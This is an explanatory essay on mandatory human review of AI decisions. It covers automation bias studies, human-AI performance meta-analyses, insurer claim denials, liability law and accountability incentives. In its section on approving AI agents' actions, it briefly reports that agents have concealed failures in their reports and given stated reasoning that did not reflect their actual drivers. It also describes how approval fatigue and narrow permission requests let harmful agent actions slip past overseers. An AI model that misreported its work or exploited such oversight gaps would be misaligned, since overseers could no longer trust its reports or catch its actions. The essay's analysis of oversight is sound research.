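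*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out the standard measure of sensitivity for experiments on perception, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of real signals a person reports, *F* is the share of non-signals they wrongly report as signals, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The insurer's careful reviewer has a 70 percent catch rate (*H*) and a 3 percent false-override rate (*F*), so her *d′* is about 2.4.

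If the simplest version of the theory holds, she could get better results by objecting only when her suspicion was stronger, without becoming any better at recognising errors. At the threshold that minimises total mistakes, she would catch about 49 percent of the wrong recommendations and change about 0.8 percent of the correct ones. She would prevent 246 errors and create 72, leaving about 326 wrong decisions instead of 435.

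Minimising the total number of mistakes makes sense only if all mistakes are equally bad. Her original threshold, at which she objected more readily, would be right if missing an error did about 3.7 times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct recommendation. That seems plausible for a denied cancer drug, but much less so for an overpaid physiotherapy bill. The laws on human review require her to be competent and to consider the evidence, but they don't specify how much doubt should be enough to object. Penalties for missed errors might move her threshold without improving her sensitivity.

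If reviewers catch more errors after their employer warns them about automation bias, they may have learned to recognise errors, or they may just be rejecting more outputs of every kind. Only an experiment that reports both the catch rate and the false-override rate (how often reviewers reject correct outputs) can show which.

Sensitivity also depends on what the reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues describe three stages in noticing an error: the relevant information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. At the insurer, a letter about failed physiotherapy might be missing from the file, overlooked on page 40, or misinterpreted by a reviewer who doesn't know that the policy requires physiotherapy before surgery. More time would help her find the letter on page 40, but not one that is missing from the file.

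Langer and colleagues extend the analysis to unfair outputs and point out that a reviewer first needs a standard of unfairness. Suppose the insurer's software refuses back surgery to more women than men. One reviewer may object to any gap in refusal rates, while another may object only to a gap between women and men with the same medical need. Both could read the same file carefully and still disagree about whether it contains an error.

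### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a human made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so they resemble mandatory review fairly closely.

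The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as the insurer's reviewers do, the gap was 0.27.

These averages hide a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns with the same design and equally accurate software:

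| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for deciding when the software is wrong. If so, mandatory human review works best where the software is weakest. Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations often introduce AI to overcome experts' imperfections and then ask the same experts to supervise it.

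Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. They found much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

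That comparison warrants some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments must have used models that companies have since replaced. The individual results also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

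The right conclusion for a legislator depends on what would happen without the law. If caseworkers would otherwise decide everything unaided, AI with a reviewer is probably an improvement. If the agency would otherwise automate the decision with software that is more accurate than its caseworkers, the evidence suggests that adding a reviewer will increase mistakes on average. A company can truthfully advertise that AI with a reviewer does better than unaided caseworkers, even when the relevant comparison is with the software alone.

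### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

Legislators also want reviewers to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's research centre has tested whether they do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

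Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much money to return to a lender, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third decided alone, another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

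The warning and the explanation had little effect. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI still favoured Germans but showed no preference for women. Those who used the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians.

The professionals didn't defer much to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, and that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

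These professionals disagreed with the software constantly, but this neither prevented discrimination nor improved their choices. A regulator who looked only at how often they disagreed would miss this and conclude that they were highly independent. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, they had the power to override the AI and a good deal of information about it, but not necessarily the intention to correct its bias.

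The experiment used artificial tasks and small payments, and a real manager would know more about an applicant than six characteristics. But interviews with 13 participants suggest that a real workplace could add other problems. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't keen to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions about when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Seeded errors could supply some of that feedback.

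### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine offers a harder test of expertise because the reviewers have years of training. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a rating to show with each image and led the radiologists to believe it came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

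*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70 percent. Under the accuracy formula, very experienced radiologists would raise that to about 71 percent, because they corrected slightly more errors than they introduced. The least experienced would lower it to about 62 percent.

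These numbers do not measure how well real screening clinics perform. Few hospitals would keep an AI that was wrong 30 percent of the time. The radiologists also never rated the images without the AI, so the drop combines the harm from its bad suggestions with the help from its good ones.

A later mammography study in the journal *Radiology* suggests part of the reason reviewers miss an AI's mistakes. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the typical reader found 39 percent of cancers when the AI missed them, down from 71 percent. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images less closely, so the problem can begin before a doctor consciously decides to trust the AI.

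False alarms may be easier to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but experience also helped in the mammography study, though not enough to make wrong advice harmless there.

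Language models could make matters worse, because they can produce fluent, confident arguments for a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. At least one trial has shown that doctors follow such models' mistakes. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so a short course may not be enough to solve the problem.

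Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Some residents would presumably have made the same mistake alone, so measuring the AI's effect requires comparing this count with how often residents make the same mistakes unaided.

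All these tests are also short, while a claims reviewer does the job for years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who used systems that simply gave them answers came to rely on them more over time. When the answers later turned bad, these people had trouble noticing even obvious errors. He therefore wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, as well as when it is new.

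### Seconds per case

Participants in the experiments have time to think, but some records from health insurers suggest that their doctors have had almost none. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal documents from Cigna, a large American insurer. Cigna's software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

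At that speed, the doctors would have needed about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours for the insurer's careful reviewer at 10 minutes per claim. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the process concerned payment for care that patients had already received. The software was a fairly simple matching tool, not the kind of AI that most current laws are meant to cover. But a doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, whatever produced the recommendation.

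Other claims about insurers are still only allegations. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth overrode doctors by using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long older patients will need care in a nursing facility. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth says that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so even if the figure is right, the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower. But the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If so, appeals could correct very few mistakes.

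Public agencies have produced more evidence about how often officials change a system's output than about how long they spend reviewing it. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk a victim of domestic violence faces. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept its score 95 percent of the time.

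A reviewer can have a low override rate without rubber-stamping, because the share of outputs she changes, *af* + (1 − *a*)*h*, depends on the software's accuracy as well as on her. At the insurer, a perfect reviewer would change 5 percent of the recommendations, the careful one 6.35 percent, and the one who skims 1 percent. Spain's figure might therefore reflect careful officers and a good system. A perfect reviewer would produce Poland's figure only if the software were right more than 99 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of a tool that sorted people by their answers to a questionnaire.

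Working reviewers do sometimes recognise errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. An unnoticed technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. The workers could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. This is encouraging, but they had independent information and a real decision to make, unlike a doctor with a batch of 50 denials.

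People may find human review reassuring even when it does little. In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI once a human is involved. A patient who learns that a doctor signed her denial may assume that the doctor examined her case, and be less inclined to appeal.

### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running programs and sending messages. Agents often ask the user for permission, so she has to act as the safeguard while trying to get her own work done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current products make it nearly impossible to be an effective safeguard.

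People who see a constant stream of permission requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. If the insurer used an agent that asked permission 12 times per claim, its reviewers would face 120,000 requests a month. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. As with override rates, this figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless requests is less likely to notice that the next one deletes a database.

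An approval request can also be too narrow to reveal the danger. Suppose the insurer's agent asks to open a patient's file, then to copy it into a summary, then to email the summary to an outside consultant. Each request may look reasonable, and the reviewer must remember all of them to notice that medical records are leaving the company. Mitchell and colleagues note that a reviewer would have to track the agent's plan, tools, earlier actions and written reasoning, which often arrive faster than she can read them. The agent's account may also be misleading, as researchers have observed agents whose stated reasoning didn't reflect what drove their actions, and others that concealed failures in their reports.

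Experienced programmers take shortcuts when they review an AI agent's work. Some read the agent's plan and assume the agent will follow it. Others accept code once it passes automatic tests. Both habits are sensible much of the time, and checking every line would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. But errors that the tests don't cover get through.

Users can also stop approving individual actions. In an analysis of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening. This may be a better use of an expert's attention if the expert is actually watching,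 but it does not comply with a law that requires a human to authorise each consequential action.

The best available response may be to ask for human review less often. Schulman's proposed leash would interrupt people only before consequential actions. Mitchell and colleagues want agents to pause at strategic points and help users catch up with what has happened. They also want employers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. They draw these ideas from decades of research on automation, but few people have tested them on agents. They also worry that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need.

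### What helps reviewers

The most popular remedy among psychologists is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. People tend to stick close to the first answer they see, so a reviewer who has already formed a view should be harder to mislead. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think first, including this one. Participants using these designs followed wrong AI advice less often than those who were just given the advice and an explanation. Participants also liked the more demanding designs least, which matters if an employer is choosing the software.

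Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer may make them less willing to accept its advice, more than it helps them tell good advice from bad. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The procedure therefore protected them against bad advice partly by making them less likely to accept any advice. It would be most useful where the reviewer is more accurate than the software, and could do harm where she isn't.

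Having reviewers give their own answer first doesn't remove the AI's influence either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms alone and then reconsidered their ratings with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. Others kept their rating but became more or less confident in it, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so a resident could become more certain without learning anything new about the image.

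Deciding first also takes a lot of time. If the insurer's reviewers had to decide each claim before seeing the AI's recommendation, they would do the whole job themselves and then compare their decision with the recommendation. The insurer could require this only for the most serious denials, but it would save little time on those claims.

The evidence on whether explanations help people work with AI is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 update found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. But this is a correlation across very different experiments, and the gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors.

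Spatola describes research from Stanford that might explain some of the inconsistency. Explanations reduce excessive reliance when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check. If the insurer's software gave the reason "the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy first, see page 12", a reviewer could check the policy, but she would have nothing to verify if the reason given was that the patient's age contributed 14 percent to the recommendation. The professionals in the Commission's experiment discriminated even though they had explanations, which were roughly of this second kind.

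There is surprisingly little direct evidence that lighter caseloads help reviewers catch more mistakes. The case for them is strong at the extremes, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases, though some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

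That experience suggests that employers should think about which cases reviewers see as well as how many. But it doesn't show how much more accurate a reviewer becomes when she spends five minutes on a case instead of one, or ten instead of five. An extra five minutes may help with a complicated file but not a simple one. It also won't help much if the evidence she needs isn't in the file, or if she can't outperform the software.

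Training and warnings have mixed records. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent, and the Pakistani trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduces how much of an AI's bias people absorb. In the Commission's experiment, however, professionals who received a warning were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one.

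Dividing a task between the person and the software looks more promising than having both do the same job. In Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, and they showed a small gain that could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the software did better alone. The experiments also differed in other ways, so these comparisons can't establish that the division caused the improvement.

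At the insurer, the software might check whether a policy covers a treatment and search the patient's record for earlier treatments. The reviewer could call the patient's doctor and judge whether an unusual condition justifies an exception. She would then add information the software doesn't have, as the call workers in Allegheny County did, and wouldn't have to guess which of its 10,000 recommendations are wrong.

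## Who answers for the outcome, and what that does to the reviewer

In most of these experiments, people lost little or nothing by approving a wrong output. Making the reviewer answer for the outcome gives her something to lose. But at the insurer, she is only one of four parties who could answer for a wrongly refused operation, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | Main sanctions |
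|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether to accept the recommendation | Discipline, loss of a licence, prosecution |
| Senior manager | Caseloads, bonuses, training, checks on suppliers | Fines and bans, where a regulator has the power |
| Deployer | Which software to use and how many reviewers to hire | Damages, regulatory fines |
| Provider | How accurate the software is and what it shows the reviewer | Damages for defective products, regulatory fines |

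The reviewer is the easiest person to identify because she signed the refusal, but she will rarely pay damages in an ordinary lawsuit. American and British courts generally hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a patient's lawyer would rather sue an insurer than somebody who earns $60 an hour. So a statute that makes the reviewer responsible matters most when it exposes her to a penalty her employer can't take on for her, such as a suspended licence or a criminal conviction.

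Companies face much larger sums. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027. Regulators will then be able to fine a provider or deployer that breaches the main duties up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The driver of Uber's test car

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, one of the researchers behind the phrase "liability sponge", also calls the person who takes the blame for a failed system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone gives way in a collision to protect the people inside, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

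The usual example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was testing a self-driving car with an employee at the wheel who was supposed to take over if something went wrong. The car hit Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the crash from the federal investigation. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise a jaywalker, so it spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, about as long as a person needs to react. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

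The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a television show on her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber's safety planning and its supervision of drivers. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and had cut its crews from two people to one.

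Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. They charged the driver, an Uber employee, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on her, but this is hard to reconcile with the settlement Uber paid to Herzberg's family, which Htin describes.

She was only partly a scapegoat, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a task that psychologists have long known people do badly, and convicting her did not change the software, the crew size or the brakes.

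Some reviewers risk blame whichever way they decide. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### Bank managers and self-driving cars in Britain

British financial regulators can punish the people above the reviewer. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking concluded that an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" protected senior bankers, according to Mondaq. When a committee had approved something, regulators struggled to hold any one member responsible. Since March 2016, every senior manager at a bank has had a written list of responsibilities. The rules were extended to insurers in December 2018 and to about 48,000 other firms a year later, according to the Financial Conduct Authority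 (FCA).

A senior manager has to take "reasonable steps" to make sure her area follows the rules, but she doesn't answer for everything that goes wrong there. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by an outside supplier, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the outsourcing. TSB itself had to pay £48.65 million. An insurer that buys AI from a provider is in a similar position, and under such a regime its managers couldn't defend themselves just by saying that they had trusted the supplier.

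Senior managers are rarely penalised, though. IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* counted 64 FCA investigations and one enforcement action, but left out the TSB fine, which came from the PRA. When the PRA later fined the former head of Wyelands Bank £118,808, it was only the third successful case by either regulator, according to JD Supra. The law firm Ashurst found that the FCA opened one investigation into a senior manager in 2024, down from 11 in 2023.

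A lack of punishments might mean managers now behave well, or that regulators still can't prove their cases. Firms do much of the disciplining themselves. Allen & Overy report that firms notified the FCA of 3,072 staff breaches of its conduct rules in 2021, up from 92 in 2016, partly because the rules had come to cover more firms. The *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* says people credit the regime with raising standards, but that the industry has persistently complained about its cost and paperwork. The regulators published a first round of reforms in April 2026.

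For AI-assisted decisions, this approach is attractive because it applies to the person who sets the caseload. A regulator could prove from the insurer's records that a manager allowed 30 seconds per claim, which is much easier than proving what a reviewer was thinking.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for driving from the person in the car to a company. If the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat is only a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors generally can't charge her over how the car drives while the system is on. The company behind the authorisation must make sure the car keeps driving safely and legally, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The user must still insure the car and take over if the car alerts her in good time. The government says it aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second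 half of 2027.

The Act wouldn't have protected Uber's driver, because a safety driver in a test car is still the driver. A user-in-charge gets immunity only because the authorities have decided that nobody needs to watch the car. Legislators who require a reviewer for insurance claims have decided that someone does need to check the software, so they can't simply copy the immunity. They could borrow the idea of testing the system first and then making a company answer for what the system does.

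### Suing the provider in Europe

The EU is making it easier to sue the company that built the software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which governments must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that sells a defective product is liable for the resulting harm even if it wasn't careless. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the directive also creates duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

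Under the directive, a provider can't reduce what it owes an injured patient by arguing that a reviewer should have caught the mistake. It may still try to recover some of the money from the reviewer's employer afterwards.

But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. A patient whose condition worsened because of defective software might have a claim, but someone who was wrongly denied a job or a loan would not. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove other kinds of claims, but abandoned it in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor on the way.

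### Assigning blame and explaining decisions

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the easier it is to explain how a person and a machine reached a decision, the harder it is to hold anyone responsible for it. They use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that follows fixed rules but can stop to ask an outside source a question. Here the source is a human, and the theory does not specify how the source finds its answers. A query counts as "real" if its answer affects which results are still possible.

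If the program makes no real queries, the person can only stop the process or let it finish. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, and Uber's driver is their example. If the program makes exactly one query, at the end, the person's answer is the result. This is an endpoint action, such as the insurer's reviewer approving or denying a claim after the software has finished with it. In an involved interaction, the program makes several real queries and uses each answer in its next steps. The insurer's reviewer might have to tell the software whether a course of massage counts as physiotherapy, then whether the patient's heart condition makes waiting dangerous, before it produces a result. In mathematical terms, trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, an endpoint action to a many-one reduction, and an involved interaction to a Turing reduction.

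Each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so an involved interaction breaks one opaque calculation into several smaller ones. But if the patient is wrongly refused after 12 exchanges, the cause might be the reviewer's third answer, the software's use of that answer, or something later. With an endpoint action, the calculation stays opaque, but it is clear who chose the result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

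The trade-off rests on an argument in ordinary prose, not on the mathematics, which defines queries and results but not blame. It also seems overstated. If the insurer logged every answer, and the software always produced the same output from the same inputs, an investigator could change the reviewer's third answer, rerun the claim and see whether the refusal disappeared. This wouldn't work if the new answer led the software to ask different questions, because nobody would know how she would have answered them. So attribution gets harder with more exchanges, but not necessarily impossible. With an endpoint action, an investigator would know who signed, but that wouldn't establish whether she could have known better.

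Chiodo and colleagues draw on British asbestos cases for situations where nobody can separate the causes. In 2006 the House of Lords held that when several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and the worker developed mesothelioma, a cancer, each employer should pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. By analogy, the insurer and the provider might each pay part of a patient's damages. But within months Parliament reversed this rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover everything from any one employer. A patient would likewise be better off if she didn't have to pursue each company separately.

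### When careful reading pays

Suppose the law makes the reviewer responsible anyway. If she cares only about her own costs, she will read carefully when:

error rate × gain in catch rate × chance of being traced × penalty > cost of reading

At the insurer, 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, and careful reading raises the share of errors caught from 20 to 70 percent, so it prevents an average of one missed error for every 40 claims. If there is a 2 percent chance that someone traces a missed error back to the reviewer, and the penalty is then $10,000, careful reading saves her an expected 1/40 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $5 per claim. It takes $10 worth of her time, so she skims. This assumes that she bears the cost of the time, as she would if the insurer paid her per claim or gave bonuses for speed.

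She would read carefully if the chance of being traced rose above 4 percent or the penalty rose above $20,000. But better software would weaken her incentive to check it. If the insurer bought software that was right 99 percent of the time, careful reading would save her only $1 per claim, and the penalty would have to exceed $100,000 for her to read carefully.

Htin judges negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Careful reading costs $10 per claim and prevents one missed error in every 40 claims, so skipping it is negligent if the average missed error does more than $400 of harm. A wrongly refused operation easily does more harm than that. But the reviewer faces an expected penalty of only $200 per missed error, so skimming can be negligent and still be in her interest.

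The formula stops being useful if the reviewer can't check the output at all. Htin gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from patterns in pixels that no doctor can see. The burden of checking is then effectively infinite, so the doctor isn't negligent for failing to do it. Htin would instead have courts presume the developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This is reasonable if making the tool easier to check takes the developer less effort than checking it takes thousands of doctors, though following a standard doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the output.

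If the authorities trace only 2 percent of errors, they could in theory set the penalty at 50 times the harm. But few reviewers could pay that, and liability insurance would weaken the incentive. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, analyses a similar problem for companies that sell human backup for AI work. Such a company could show that its backup is real by promising to pay the client if it fails. To cover the client's losses on average, the payment must equal the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If clients can prove only half of all failures, the payment must be double the loss. Bauer argues that American courts won't enforce payments much above the actual loss. English courts might if they accepted that clients have a legitimate interest in keeping human backup available, but he knows of no court that has done so.

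The model leaves out conscience, and many reviewers would read the file because they care about the patient. It shows that a large but unlikely penalty adds little to a reviewer's incentive to read the file.

### Punishing only missed errors

Penalties also affect how readily a reviewer objects once she has read the file. Suppose she thinks a recommendation to approve treatment has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If she faces an expected penalty of $200 for missing an error and nothing for a needless override, accepting the recommendation costs her an expected $10 and rejecting it costs nothing. So she rejects it, though she is 95 percent sure it is right, and with these penalties any doubt at all would lead her to do the same. In general, objecting lowers her expected penalty when her probability that the output is wrong exceeds *n*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the penalty for a miss and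 *n* the penalty for a needless override.

Suppose fear of punishment makes the insurer's careful reviewer object more readily, so that she catches 90 percent of errors instead of 70. If she has not become better at recognising errors, the standard signal-detection model implies that she will also change about 13 percent of the correct recommendations instead of 3. She would then miss 50 errors a month but create about 1,240 new ones. The insurer would make nearly 1,300 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if it had followed the software.

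An employer that punishes only overrides gets the opposite result, because agreeing is then always safe. To avoid both problems, an employer should punish each kind of mistake in proportion to the harm it does. This is difficult in practice because one kind is noticed more often than the other. A patient may complain about a refusal, but nobody complains about an unnecessary scan that the insurer paid for.

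### Does accountability improve judgement?

In the best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias, by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for other parts of the task, such as their speed, didn't improve in the same way. An insurer that holds reviewers to account for claims closed per hour therefore shouldn't expect them to catch more mistakes.

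The result may not apply to professionals. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried something similar with 25 airline pilots, and telling pilots they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible might improve performance, or conscientious pilots might just both feel responsible and check their instruments, but either way a statute can assign responsibility more easily than it can make people feel it.

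Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and found that accountability often makes people defend themselves instead of thinking harder. It helps most when people learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed person who cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. A reviewer who knows that her manager wants more denials can please him without thinking much about the claim. If she has to explain her decision to a court two years later, she has strong reason to defend it.

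Professional tennis has provided a test outside the laboratory. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would show the whole stadium whether the umpire had been wrong. David Almog and colleagues (2024) found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall once this was possible. But umpires also became more willing to call balls in, so they wrongly called fewer balls out and missed more balls that had landed out. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires came to care 37 percent more about wrongly calling a ball out. No one fined the umpires, so a high chance of public correction was apparently enough to change their behaviour, including which mistakes they made.

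### What jurors think of a radiologist who overrules the AI

Doctors also have to consider how a jury might view a disagreement with the software. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 percent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The results for the cancer case were similar.

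AI therefore increased the radiologist's legal risk when it disagreed with him, but its agreement didn't clearly protect him compared with having no AI. If radiologists expect juries to react this way, their safest course is to accept whatever the AI flags, which could mean more unnecessary scans and biopsies for healthy patients. The experiment included no healthy patients, since every case involved a missed disease.

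Participants who learned that many of the AI's alarms were false were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had overruled it. This is sensible, because a doctor who ignores a frequently mistaken alarm isn't necessarily careless. But the participants were reading short summaries online, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before they decide.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

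Lawyers who use AI to write court filings already work under much of the proposed package. They hold licences and sign their filings, and courts can fine them. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law she relies on. Language models sometimes invent court cases, but a lawyer should be able to catch these easily by looking up each case.

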